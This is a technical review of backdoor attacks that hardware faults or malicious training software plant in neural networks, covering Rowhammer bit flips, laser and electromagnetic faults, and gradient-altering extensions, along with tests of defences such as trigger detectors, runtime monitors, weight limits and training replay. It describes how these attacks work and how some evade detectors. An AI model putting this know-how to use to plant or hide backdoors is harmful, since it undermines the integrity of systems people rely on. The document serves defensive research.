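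One could argue that this isn't a backdoor. The yellow sticker works on any stop sign, and someone can use it without knowing the weights. To make a fooling input, the attacker has to use the weights in a separate calculation for each picture, which is also how attackers make adversarial examples. On this view, the faults only made adversarial examples easier to find, or steered them towards one class.

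Formal definitions don't always help. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Realistic Backdoor Injection Attacks on DNNs using Rowhammer*, write that a network f with weights θ has a backdoor if

f(x, θ) = y and f(x + Δx, θ) = ỹ,

where y is the correct label, Δx is a small change to the input and ỹ is the attacker's label. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found in honestly trained networks satisfy both equations. To exclude them, the definition would have to mention what the network does without the attack.

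There is still a good case for the word "backdoor" if the faults taught the network a rule it would not otherwise have learned, namely that a silent layer means the target class. The trigger is then a state of the layer, which many different pictures can produce. Controls with benign models could show whether the network learned such a rule.

The simplest control is to run the finished fooling input through a benign model, but this doesn't settle whether the input relies on a planted backdoor. The benign model may keep the original class only because an adversarial example for one network often fails on another, even when neither has been tampered with.

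A second control therefore repeats the search on the benign model, using that model's own weights, the same layer and the same number of iterations. Suppose the search gets the infected model to classify 980 of 1,000 photographs as owls. A result of 950 on the benign model would mean the faults added very little, while a result of 5 would mean they created the weakness. Using several benign models trained with the same settings would be best, because the default class for a silent layer can vary between training runs, and a single model might default to owls by chance.

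The feature-map study by Cai and colleagues includes this second control, and the result supports calling their attack a backdoor. *DeepBaR* reports neither control.

Even a clear result would not show what the attacker gains from the faults. Showing that would require comparing the fooling inputs with ordinary adversarial examples for the same photographs on a benign model. The faults would have given the attacker something useful if the fooling inputs needed much smaller changes, or if the attacker could compute them from far fewer weights.

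### Bit flips after training

Attackers can also plant a backdoor after training. Targeted Bit Trojan, by Rakin and colleagues, was the first such attack to use bit flips. It finds neurons that strongly influence the target class's score and computes a trigger that activates them. It then flips bits in the last layer's weights so that these neurons push the model's output towards the target class. According to Hommes and colleagues, most later attacks also target low-precision models and need up to about 100 flips.

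*Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) planted backdoors in several applications while keeping every weight within a narrow range around its original value. Such small changes could pass for rounding errors. For example, saving a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ at 8 bits instead of 16 can change it by about 33%. This attack doesn't need a hardware fault, but Tol and colleagues point out that the attacker must trick someone into using the altered model or have enough privileges to replace it.

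Tol and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor with Rowhammer on real memory. They first tested 128 megabytes of it and found 381,962 cells that flipped, or 0.036% of the total. That is about 12 in each 4-kilobyte page, but they put the average at 34 and based their estimates on the higher figure. If the attack needs to flip one particular bit in a page, the 128 megabytes almost certainly contain a suitable page. The probability falls to about 3% for two particular bits in the same page and 0.003% for three. Earlier methods had assumed that an attacker could flip any bit, but Tol and colleagues allowed only one flip per page.

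They then searched for a weight change Δθ and a trigger Δx using the loss

(1 − α) · ℓ(f(x, θ + Δθ), y) + α · ℓ(f(x + Δx, θ + Δθ), ỹ).

The first term is small when the model classifies ordinary images correctly, the second is small when it assigns triggered images to the target class, and α sets the balance between them. A victim who unknowingly trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned images minimises nearly the same loss. Here the attacker trains a private copy of the model on the poisoned data, within the restrictions imposed by the memory, and transfers the result to the victim's model by flipping bits.

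Ten bit flips were enough to plant a backdoor in a small image network with 2.2 million bits of weights. The model then put 94% of triggered images into the target class and still classified over 91% of test images correctly. The attacker needed the model's architecture and weights and a small set of test images, but no training data or administrator rights.

In 2025, Li and colleagues reduced the number of flips to one with OneFlip, an attack on models that store their weights at full precision. In one example, the flip changes the third lowest exponent bit of a last-layer weight from 0 to 1, raising the weight from about 0.107 to 1.71. This multiplies the weight by 16, as the flips in the feature-map attack do to activations. The attacker also computes a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding this weight, so the flip mainly affects triggered images, as in *DeepVenom*.

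Other attacks relax different requirements. *Tossing in the Dark* (2024) presents an attack that needs only partial knowledge of the model. *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) flips bits in the page table, which records where each block of data is in memory. The computer then reads the wrong block in place of some of the weights, though the weights haven't changed.

All these attacks change the copy of the model in working memory, or the way the computer finds it, while the file on the disk stays intact. When the owner restarts the program or moves the model to another machine, the computer loads the original weights and the backdoor is gone. Tol and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the attack leaves no trace after the model is unloaded except the wrong answers it gave. Cai and colleagues consider it the main weakness, and it was one of their reasons for moving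 the bit flips to the training phase.

Restarting the program does not always reload the weights from disk. Operating systems often keep recently used files in memory, so a bit flip in that cached copy could remain after the program ends and affect the next program that opens the file. The flips would also become permanent if the owner saved the altered model to disk. To be sure of removing the backdoor, the owner has to clear the cached copy and load the weights from a file saved before the attack.

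### Backdoors that a fault activates

In the attack that Hommes and colleagues published in July 2026, a hardware fault activates the backdoor, so the image needs no trigger pattern. Reloading the model doesn't remove the backdoor, because it is already in the weights when the owner installs the model. In Targeted Bit Trojan, by contrast, the fault creates the backdoor and a pattern in the image activates it.

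The attacker can plant the backdoor by tampering with the training, as in the feature-map attack but with changed labels, or by editing the finished weights. For the second method, Hommes and colleagues picked one byte in the output of the second convolutional layer. They edited the weights in parts of three later layers so that a value of 127 in that byte would raise the score of the target class. This required no training data. The edited digit classifier had a clean accuracy of 97.4% and chose the target class for 99.2% of images when the byte was set to 127.

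Producing that value on a real chip with electromagnetic pulses usually took several attempts. When the pulses targeted a single multiplication instruction, 13% had the intended effect, and the first success came after a median of six tries. In a larger network for colour photographs, only 5.8% worked, or one success per 17 tries on average. Brief voltage glitches aimed at whole convolution functions worked almost every time. Once the byte had the right value, the model always gave the attacker's answer.

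As in *DeepLaser*, the program signalled on one of the board's pins when the targeted operation began. Hommes and colleagues expect a real attacker to find the right moment by practising on an identical board and measuring the victim device's physical emissions.

The evidence that the backdoor is real is clearly stronger for this attack than for *FooBaR*. A single fault of this kind didn't noticeably affect a normal model, so the wrong answers must come from the planted weights. The attacker also doesn't have to calculate a fooling input. Unlike a pulse, though, a fooling input could be sent from anywhere in the world.

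### Backdoors planted through training software

Breier and colleagues acknowledge that software can plant the same backdoor as a hardware fault. In the *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR* simulations, the researchers planted every backdoor by changing the training code. Tol and colleagues cite earlier work in which compromised training code planted a backdoor even though the victim used clean data on their own computer.

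Rahaman and colleagues show how such code could reach a victim. Training software accepts extensions from outside developers, partly because no single program can support every kind of chip. An attacker could publish a malicious extension advertised as speeding up training and wait for people to install it. Rahaman and colleagues built one for ONNX Runtime, a program for training and running models. The extension can read and change the gradients after the computer calculates them and before it updates the weights.

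Their main backdoor attack combines the extension with a little data poisoning. An accomplice adds an image with a visible trigger and a hidden signal to the training data. When the extension detects the signal, it amplifies that image's gradient, stores it and feeds it back into later batches. With a single poisoned image, the attack succeeded over 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In principle, a data audit could find the image, but it would be one among tens of thousands or more.

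An extension with access to activations and labels could also carry out the attack in *FooBaR* without poisoned images. It would read each image's label and zero the chosen layer whenever the label was 8. This would remove the two hardest parts of the physical attack, picking out the target class and producing the faults accurately.

Checking only the dataset and the finished model would not detect the extension, just as it would not detect a hardware fault. But the extension leaves a file on the victim's computer that an expert could examine, while a fault leaves the training program unchanged. A digital signature on the package would not help much, because it confirms only who published the code, not what the code does to the gradients.

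Hardware faults are therefore most useful to an attacker who can run code on the training machine but cannot tamper with the training program. An attacker who can persuade the victim to install an extension does not need Rowhammer. The attacker in *DeepVenom* runs an unprivileged program on the same machine as the victim and has no access to the victim's code or files.

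## Tests of detection, repair and prevention

The few tests of defences against these backdoors come from the researchers who designed the attacks. Breier and colleagues partly tested a way to detect the *FooBaR* backdoor, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues tried to repair one infected network, and Cai and colleagues tried further training and a limit on weight size as defences. Most other proposals address different faults, and nobody appears to have tried them on these backdoors.

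Checking the dataset doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the attacker never changes the data. Nor does a checksum of the finished model, which is a short number computed from the file that almost certainly changes if the file changes. Training is supposed to change the weights, so the owner can record a reference checksum only afterward, when the weights already contain the backdoor. The infected file therefore passes every later check against that checksum.

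Checksums taken during training might detect the bit flips used in *DeepVenom*. Weights should change only when the training program updates them, so the program could compute a checksum after each update and recompute it just before the next. A bit flipped in between would cause a mismatch. This idea is untested, and it would miss a fault that skips an instruction, because the program would then make a normal update based on wrong numbers.

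### Searching the finished model

Breier and colleagues suggest that owners test their own model by attacking it. The owner assumes that an attacker faulted certain neurons, computes fooling images that silence those neurons and runs the images through the model. If the model assigns a large share of the images to one class with high confidence, the owner should treat it as infected and retrain it. In the fully connected network, each image took between five seconds and a minute to compute.

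The share of images in one class is a poor warning sign by itself, because benign models also put many such images into one class, and put all of them there when the whole layer is silent. The check therefore depends on the confidence, but the published confidence figures for benign models include impossible values. Breier and colleagues also didn't run the complete check on a set of infected and benign models to count missed backdoors and false alarms.

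In the simulations, the researchers knew which neurons they had faulted. A network's owner would have to guess the layer, the number of faulted neurons and which ones. There are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose 25 neurons out of 128. Silencing the whole layer would avoid having to choose neurons, but a network that learned with only 25 neurons silent may respond differently when all 128 are.

The owner can set a layer's outputs to zero in software and see which class the model chooses, and how confidently. This is easier than computing images, as the attacker must, and takes one forward pass per layer, so the owner can try every layer. The test would suit the attack in *DeepBaR*, which faults whole layers, but the paper doesn't report trying it. The owner would still need to know how confident a benign model is in its default class. A check for high confidence could also miss the backdoor in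 DenseNet-121, where no successful fooling image exceeded 10% confidence.

Other detectors look for a trigger. Neural Cleanse (2019), for example, computes for each class a small pattern that makes the model assign many different images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the owner has reason to suspect a backdoor.

Breier and colleagues argue that defences of this kind don't apply to *FooBaR*, because it has no fixed trigger. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues write that existing backdoor defences target poisoned data and don't effectively protect against faults. This is plausible for inputs that the attacker computes one by one. Each picture needs its own changes to silence the layer, so there may be no small pattern that works on many pictures. But neither group ran such a detector on an infected model.

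The argument is weaker for *DeepVenom*, which uses one fixed patch for all images. Cai and colleagues suggest it could evade Neural Cleanse because the trigger acts on neurons inside the network, but the patch still makes the model output the target class, which is the effect Neural Cleanse searches for. The patch's size might be a better reason to expect Neural Cleanse to fail. In the convolutional networks, the patch covers almost a tenth of the image, and a benign model may have equally large patches that make it output each class. The vision transformer's trigger is much smaller and hardly works without the bit flips, so it should be easier to find. Cai and colleagues didn't test any of this.

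The earlier feature-map study unintentionally came close to testing this kind of detection, since its trigger search worked far better on the infected VGG16 than on a benign one. An owner who ran the same search for all ten classes might therefore see the target class stand out.

Hommes and colleagues ran representative detectors on their backdoor, which a fault activates during use, and it evaded them. They could extend the detectors to catch it, but only by making strong assumptions about the fault. An owner who uses the *FooBaR* check has to make similar assumptions.

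### Watching the model in use

Fooling inputs for *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR* silence part or all of a layer, an unusual pattern that a monitor could look for. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware counters that record statistics for each layer, including the share of outputs that are zero. A small classifier on the chip then classifies the model's behavior as normal or abnormal. It detected up to 98% of bit-flip attacks on vision models and between 74% and 95% on language models. The monitoring slowed the models by about 10% and increased their energy use by less than 3%.

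These tests covered only bit flips in finished models. The system compares the model's activity with a profile recorded while the model was clean. A model infected during training has no clean period, so its profile would include the backdoor's weights as normal. The profile might still reveal fooling inputs, because they silence a whole layer and ordinary images rarely do. Attacks on a few neurons would be harder to spot, and so would *DeepVenom*'s trigger, which makes neurons more active.

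### Training on fooling images

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues tried to repair a VGG-19 model whose target class was the great grey owl. They used adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly. They computed 1,000 fooling images from ImageNet training photographs and fine-tuned the model on these and 34,745 ordinary images. Afterwards, the attack succeeded on about 5.33% of roughly 3,000 fooling images.

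Training on the new fooling images with their correct labels could remove the backdoor. During the attack, the layer is silent only for owls, so the network learns to associate silence with owls. The fooling images also bring the layer close to silence, but they show many different things, so silence would no longer predict any particular class. But the network could instead learn to recognise each picture from the little activity that remains, which would leave its response to complete silence unchanged.

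The result does not show which of these happened. The paper describes the test images as "the set of roughly 3K fooling images" and does not mention recomputing them for the repaired model. If the researchers reused images computed for the infected model, some of the drop may have occurred only because those images no longer silenced the layer once the weights changed. An attacker with the new weights could compute new images, so a test of the repair would have to repeat the attacker's search on the repaired model.

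Martínez-Mejía and colleagues report no comparison with a model fine-tuned on the 34,745 ordinary images alone, which would have shown how much the fooling images contributed. They also don't give the clean accuracy after the repair or say which layer they had faulted. They call the experiment preliminary, but they write in the introduction that attack success drops to roughly 5% "regardless the architecture", although they report a result only for VGG-19.

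In practice, the owner would not know which layer to silence when computing the images. Not knowing the target class matters less, because the loss in *DeepBaR*'s image search doesn't depend on it. VGG-19 has 18 ReLU layers, so the owner could compute images for all of them, but nobody has tested whether one round of training can repair every layer.

### Further training on clean data

Breier and colleagues expect retraining without faults to defeat *FooBaR*, while *DeepVenom*'s backdoor survived extended fine-tuning almost intact. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because Breier and colleagues are describing something different from *DeepVenom*'s backdoor, namely fooling inputs that fit one exact set of weights. Even small changes to the weights can spoil these inputs.

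*DeepVenom*'s patch has much more room for error. Cai and colleagues optimised it on five copies of the network with different weights, so it had to work despite such differences. It also strongly activates features that the network needs to recognise the target class, and further training on the same task should not remove them. Repeated rounds of flips also help the backdoor last, since it faded badly in two networks after a single round.

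The association that *FooBaR* plants could still remain after its fooling inputs stop working, though nobody has tested this. If ordinary images never reduce the layer's outputs to zero, training on clean data gives the network few examples that would correct its response to those zeros.

If the owner starts again from random weights instead of adding more epochs, and trains on a machine the attacker can't reach, nothing of the old backdoor remains. A victim of *DeepVenom* could download the public model again and repeat the fine-tuning elsewhere, which takes much less computation than training a large network from scratch.

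### Limiting the weights

A flipped exponent bit can push a weight outside the range of values that its layer had in the public model. Cai and colleagues therefore tested a program that resets any weight above the layer's original maximum to that maximum, and any weight below the original minimum to that minimum. Suppose the original maximum is 0.3. If a flip raised a weight from 0.03 to 0.48, the program would lower it to 0.3. It would not change a weight raised from 0.01 to 0.16, because 0.16 is still within the original range.

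They tried the limit on two of their five combinations of network and dataset. The table also includes the success rates of the trigger alone from the main experiment.

| Network and dataset | Trigger alone | Flips, no limit | Flips, with limit | Adapted attack, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, GTSRB | 18.0% | 98.8% (19 flips) | 17.7% (19 flips) | 91.3% (52 flips) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 97.8% (15 flips) | 61.7% (15 flips) | 92.2% (46 flips) |

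In VGG16, the limit cancelled the effect of the flips, since the trigger alone achieves the remaining 17.7%. In ResNet18, the flips still added about 15 percentage points.

Cai and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knows about the limit. The adapted attack applies the same limit to the attacker's local copies while searching for bits, so it chooses flips that still work afterwards. This restored most of the success rate. (The paper's text gives 91.8% for VGG16, which is the average of the two networks.)

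The defence still makes the attack harder, since the attacker needs about three times as many flips, each with a matching weak cell in memory. Cai and colleagues don't report how the limit affects clean accuracy, but they conclude that stronger limits are necessary. One possibility, which they did not test, is to compare each weight with its starting value in the public model. Fine-tuning normally changes weights only slightly, so a weight that has grown sixteenfold would stand out, though one that has doubled might not.

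### Preventing faults and catching them early

Repeating an instruction can protect against faults that make the processor skip it. In the ReLU program that Breier and colleagues attacked with a laser, a second copy of the jump would still run if the processor skipped the first, so the attacker would have to skip both. Designers of encryption software already use two or three copies of an instruction, or replace a vulnerable instruction with a fault-tolerant sequence.

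Breier and colleagues warn that doubling or tripling a whole neural network computation would add an extremely large amount of work. An embedded processor can encrypt a block of data in a few dozen clock cycles, while deep learning takes several orders of magnitude more. But defending against only the ReLU-skip fault might just require duplicating the ReLU. In the digit classifier, a neuron in the first layer performs 784 multiplications for every ReLU, so the duplication should add little computation. The attacker could look for another instruction to skip, and nobody appears to have measured how well this defence works during training or how much it slows training down.

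Hardware designers can build several circuits that do the same calculation and compare the results, but this takes more chip area and power. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers used lasers to cause identical faults in two such circuits at once. They also mention sensors that detect disturbances near a chip. Error-correcting memory makes Rowhammer attacks harder but does not protect against skipped instructions.

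A cheaper method checks matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in a neural network. If C = AB, then adding up each column of C must give the same result as adding up each column of A and multiplying those sums by B. For example,

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50],

where semicolons separate the rows. The columns of C add up to 62 and 72. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. If a fault changes the 43 to 47, the first column adds up to 66 and the check fails.

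The check would miss the faults in all four attacks. A ReLU-skip fault occurs after the multiplication, and the feature-map attack changes results that the computer has already stored. *DeepVenom* changes the weights before the multiplication, so the computer correctly multiplies the wrong weights. For example, if a flipped bit turns the 7 in B into a 5, the first column of C adds up to 50, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 5 is also 50.

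Recent work on accidental faults covers training. Xia and colleagues repeat part of the attention calculation in language models and compare the two results. In four layers of each model, they also check whether the output has grown or shrunk by a different amount on one processor than on the others. They also scale the gradients so that bit flips do less damage. In two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, these measures kept the final loss almost the same as in training without faults and increased the running time by 1.65% and 6.76%. ATTNChecker, an earlier method that uses matrix checksums in the attention layers, increased it by 7.65% and 36.7% in the same tests and hardly reduced the final damage from faults that hit ten values at a time.

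The monitors can also miss small faults. When Xia and colleagues tested their comparison of output sizes on its own, it detected 35% of ten-value faults in one model and 15% in the other. Those faults flipped four random bits per value, which can produce enormous numbers, but *FooBaR* replaces values with zeros and may fault only 25 at a time.

*SpareTrain*, another 2026 method that Xia and colleagues describe, duplicates the full computation and uses the processor's idle periods to save time. In principle, it could catch a ReLU-skip fault unless the attacker caused the fault in both runs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* presents a lighter approach that flags suspicious weight updates and recomputes the latest training step. This approach worked on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

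A backdoor attack might not cause suspicious updates. In *DeepBaR*, a batch of 64 images usually contains at most one faulted image. If the model spreads its prediction for that image evenly over 1,000 classes, that image's loss is ln 1000, or about 6.9. This adds about 0.11 to the batch's average loss, which is probably too little to stand out from normal variation.

### Replaying parts of the training

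An owner could also save the training state at intervals and later repeat some of the steps on another machine. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that comparing two complete runs doesn't work, because runs that start from different random weights end with different, equally valid models. But a few steps are reproducible, apart from small rounding differences, if they start from the same saved state and use the same batches.

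*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check companies that train models for other people. The company saves the training state at regular intervals and commits to the saved files, so that it can't change them later. A verifier then picks intervals at random, repeats the training in them and compares the gradients at the end of each interval. The researchers based the acceptable difference on the rounding differences they measured between ten types of graphics processor.

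In tests, the method caught every attack, including skipped data, reduced precision and an attack designed to stay within the accepted difference. Checking added 14.3% to the computation for one language model. With fixed training settings, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of intervals of honest training.

Su and colleagues had dishonest companies in mind, not hardware faults. But a fault also makes the original training differ from a faithful replay, so the same approach could work if the attacker can't disturb the second machine. The chance of replaying at least one disturbed interval is

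P = 1 − C(K − D, q) / C(K, q),

where K is the number of intervals, D the number disturbed, q the number replayed, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k items from n. *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR* inject faults throughout training, so nearly any interval would do. *DeepVenom* is harder to catch. In VGG16 it flipped bits in seven rounds. If the owner divides the run into 100 intervals and the rounds fall into seven of them, replaying ten finds at least one disturbed interval 53% of the time. Replaying 30 raises this to about 93%.

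Even in the right interval, the difference between the original run and the replay must be large enough to notice. Nobody appears to have tested whether one flipped bit among millions of weights, or one faulted image in a batch, exceeds the limits that Su and colleagues use. For a flipped bit, comparing weights might be easier than comparing gradients. A weight that is 0.16 in the original run and 0.01 in the replay differs by far more than rounding would cause.

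Stronger guarantees require much more computation. *Verde* (2025) has several servers run the same job, and a referee determines which one is wrong if their results differ. This at least doubles the computation, and it would miss a hardware fault that the attacker caused identically on every server. A cryptographic proof would avoid repeating the work, but *Verde* cites about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 125 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 5,000 steps would take about 52 days.
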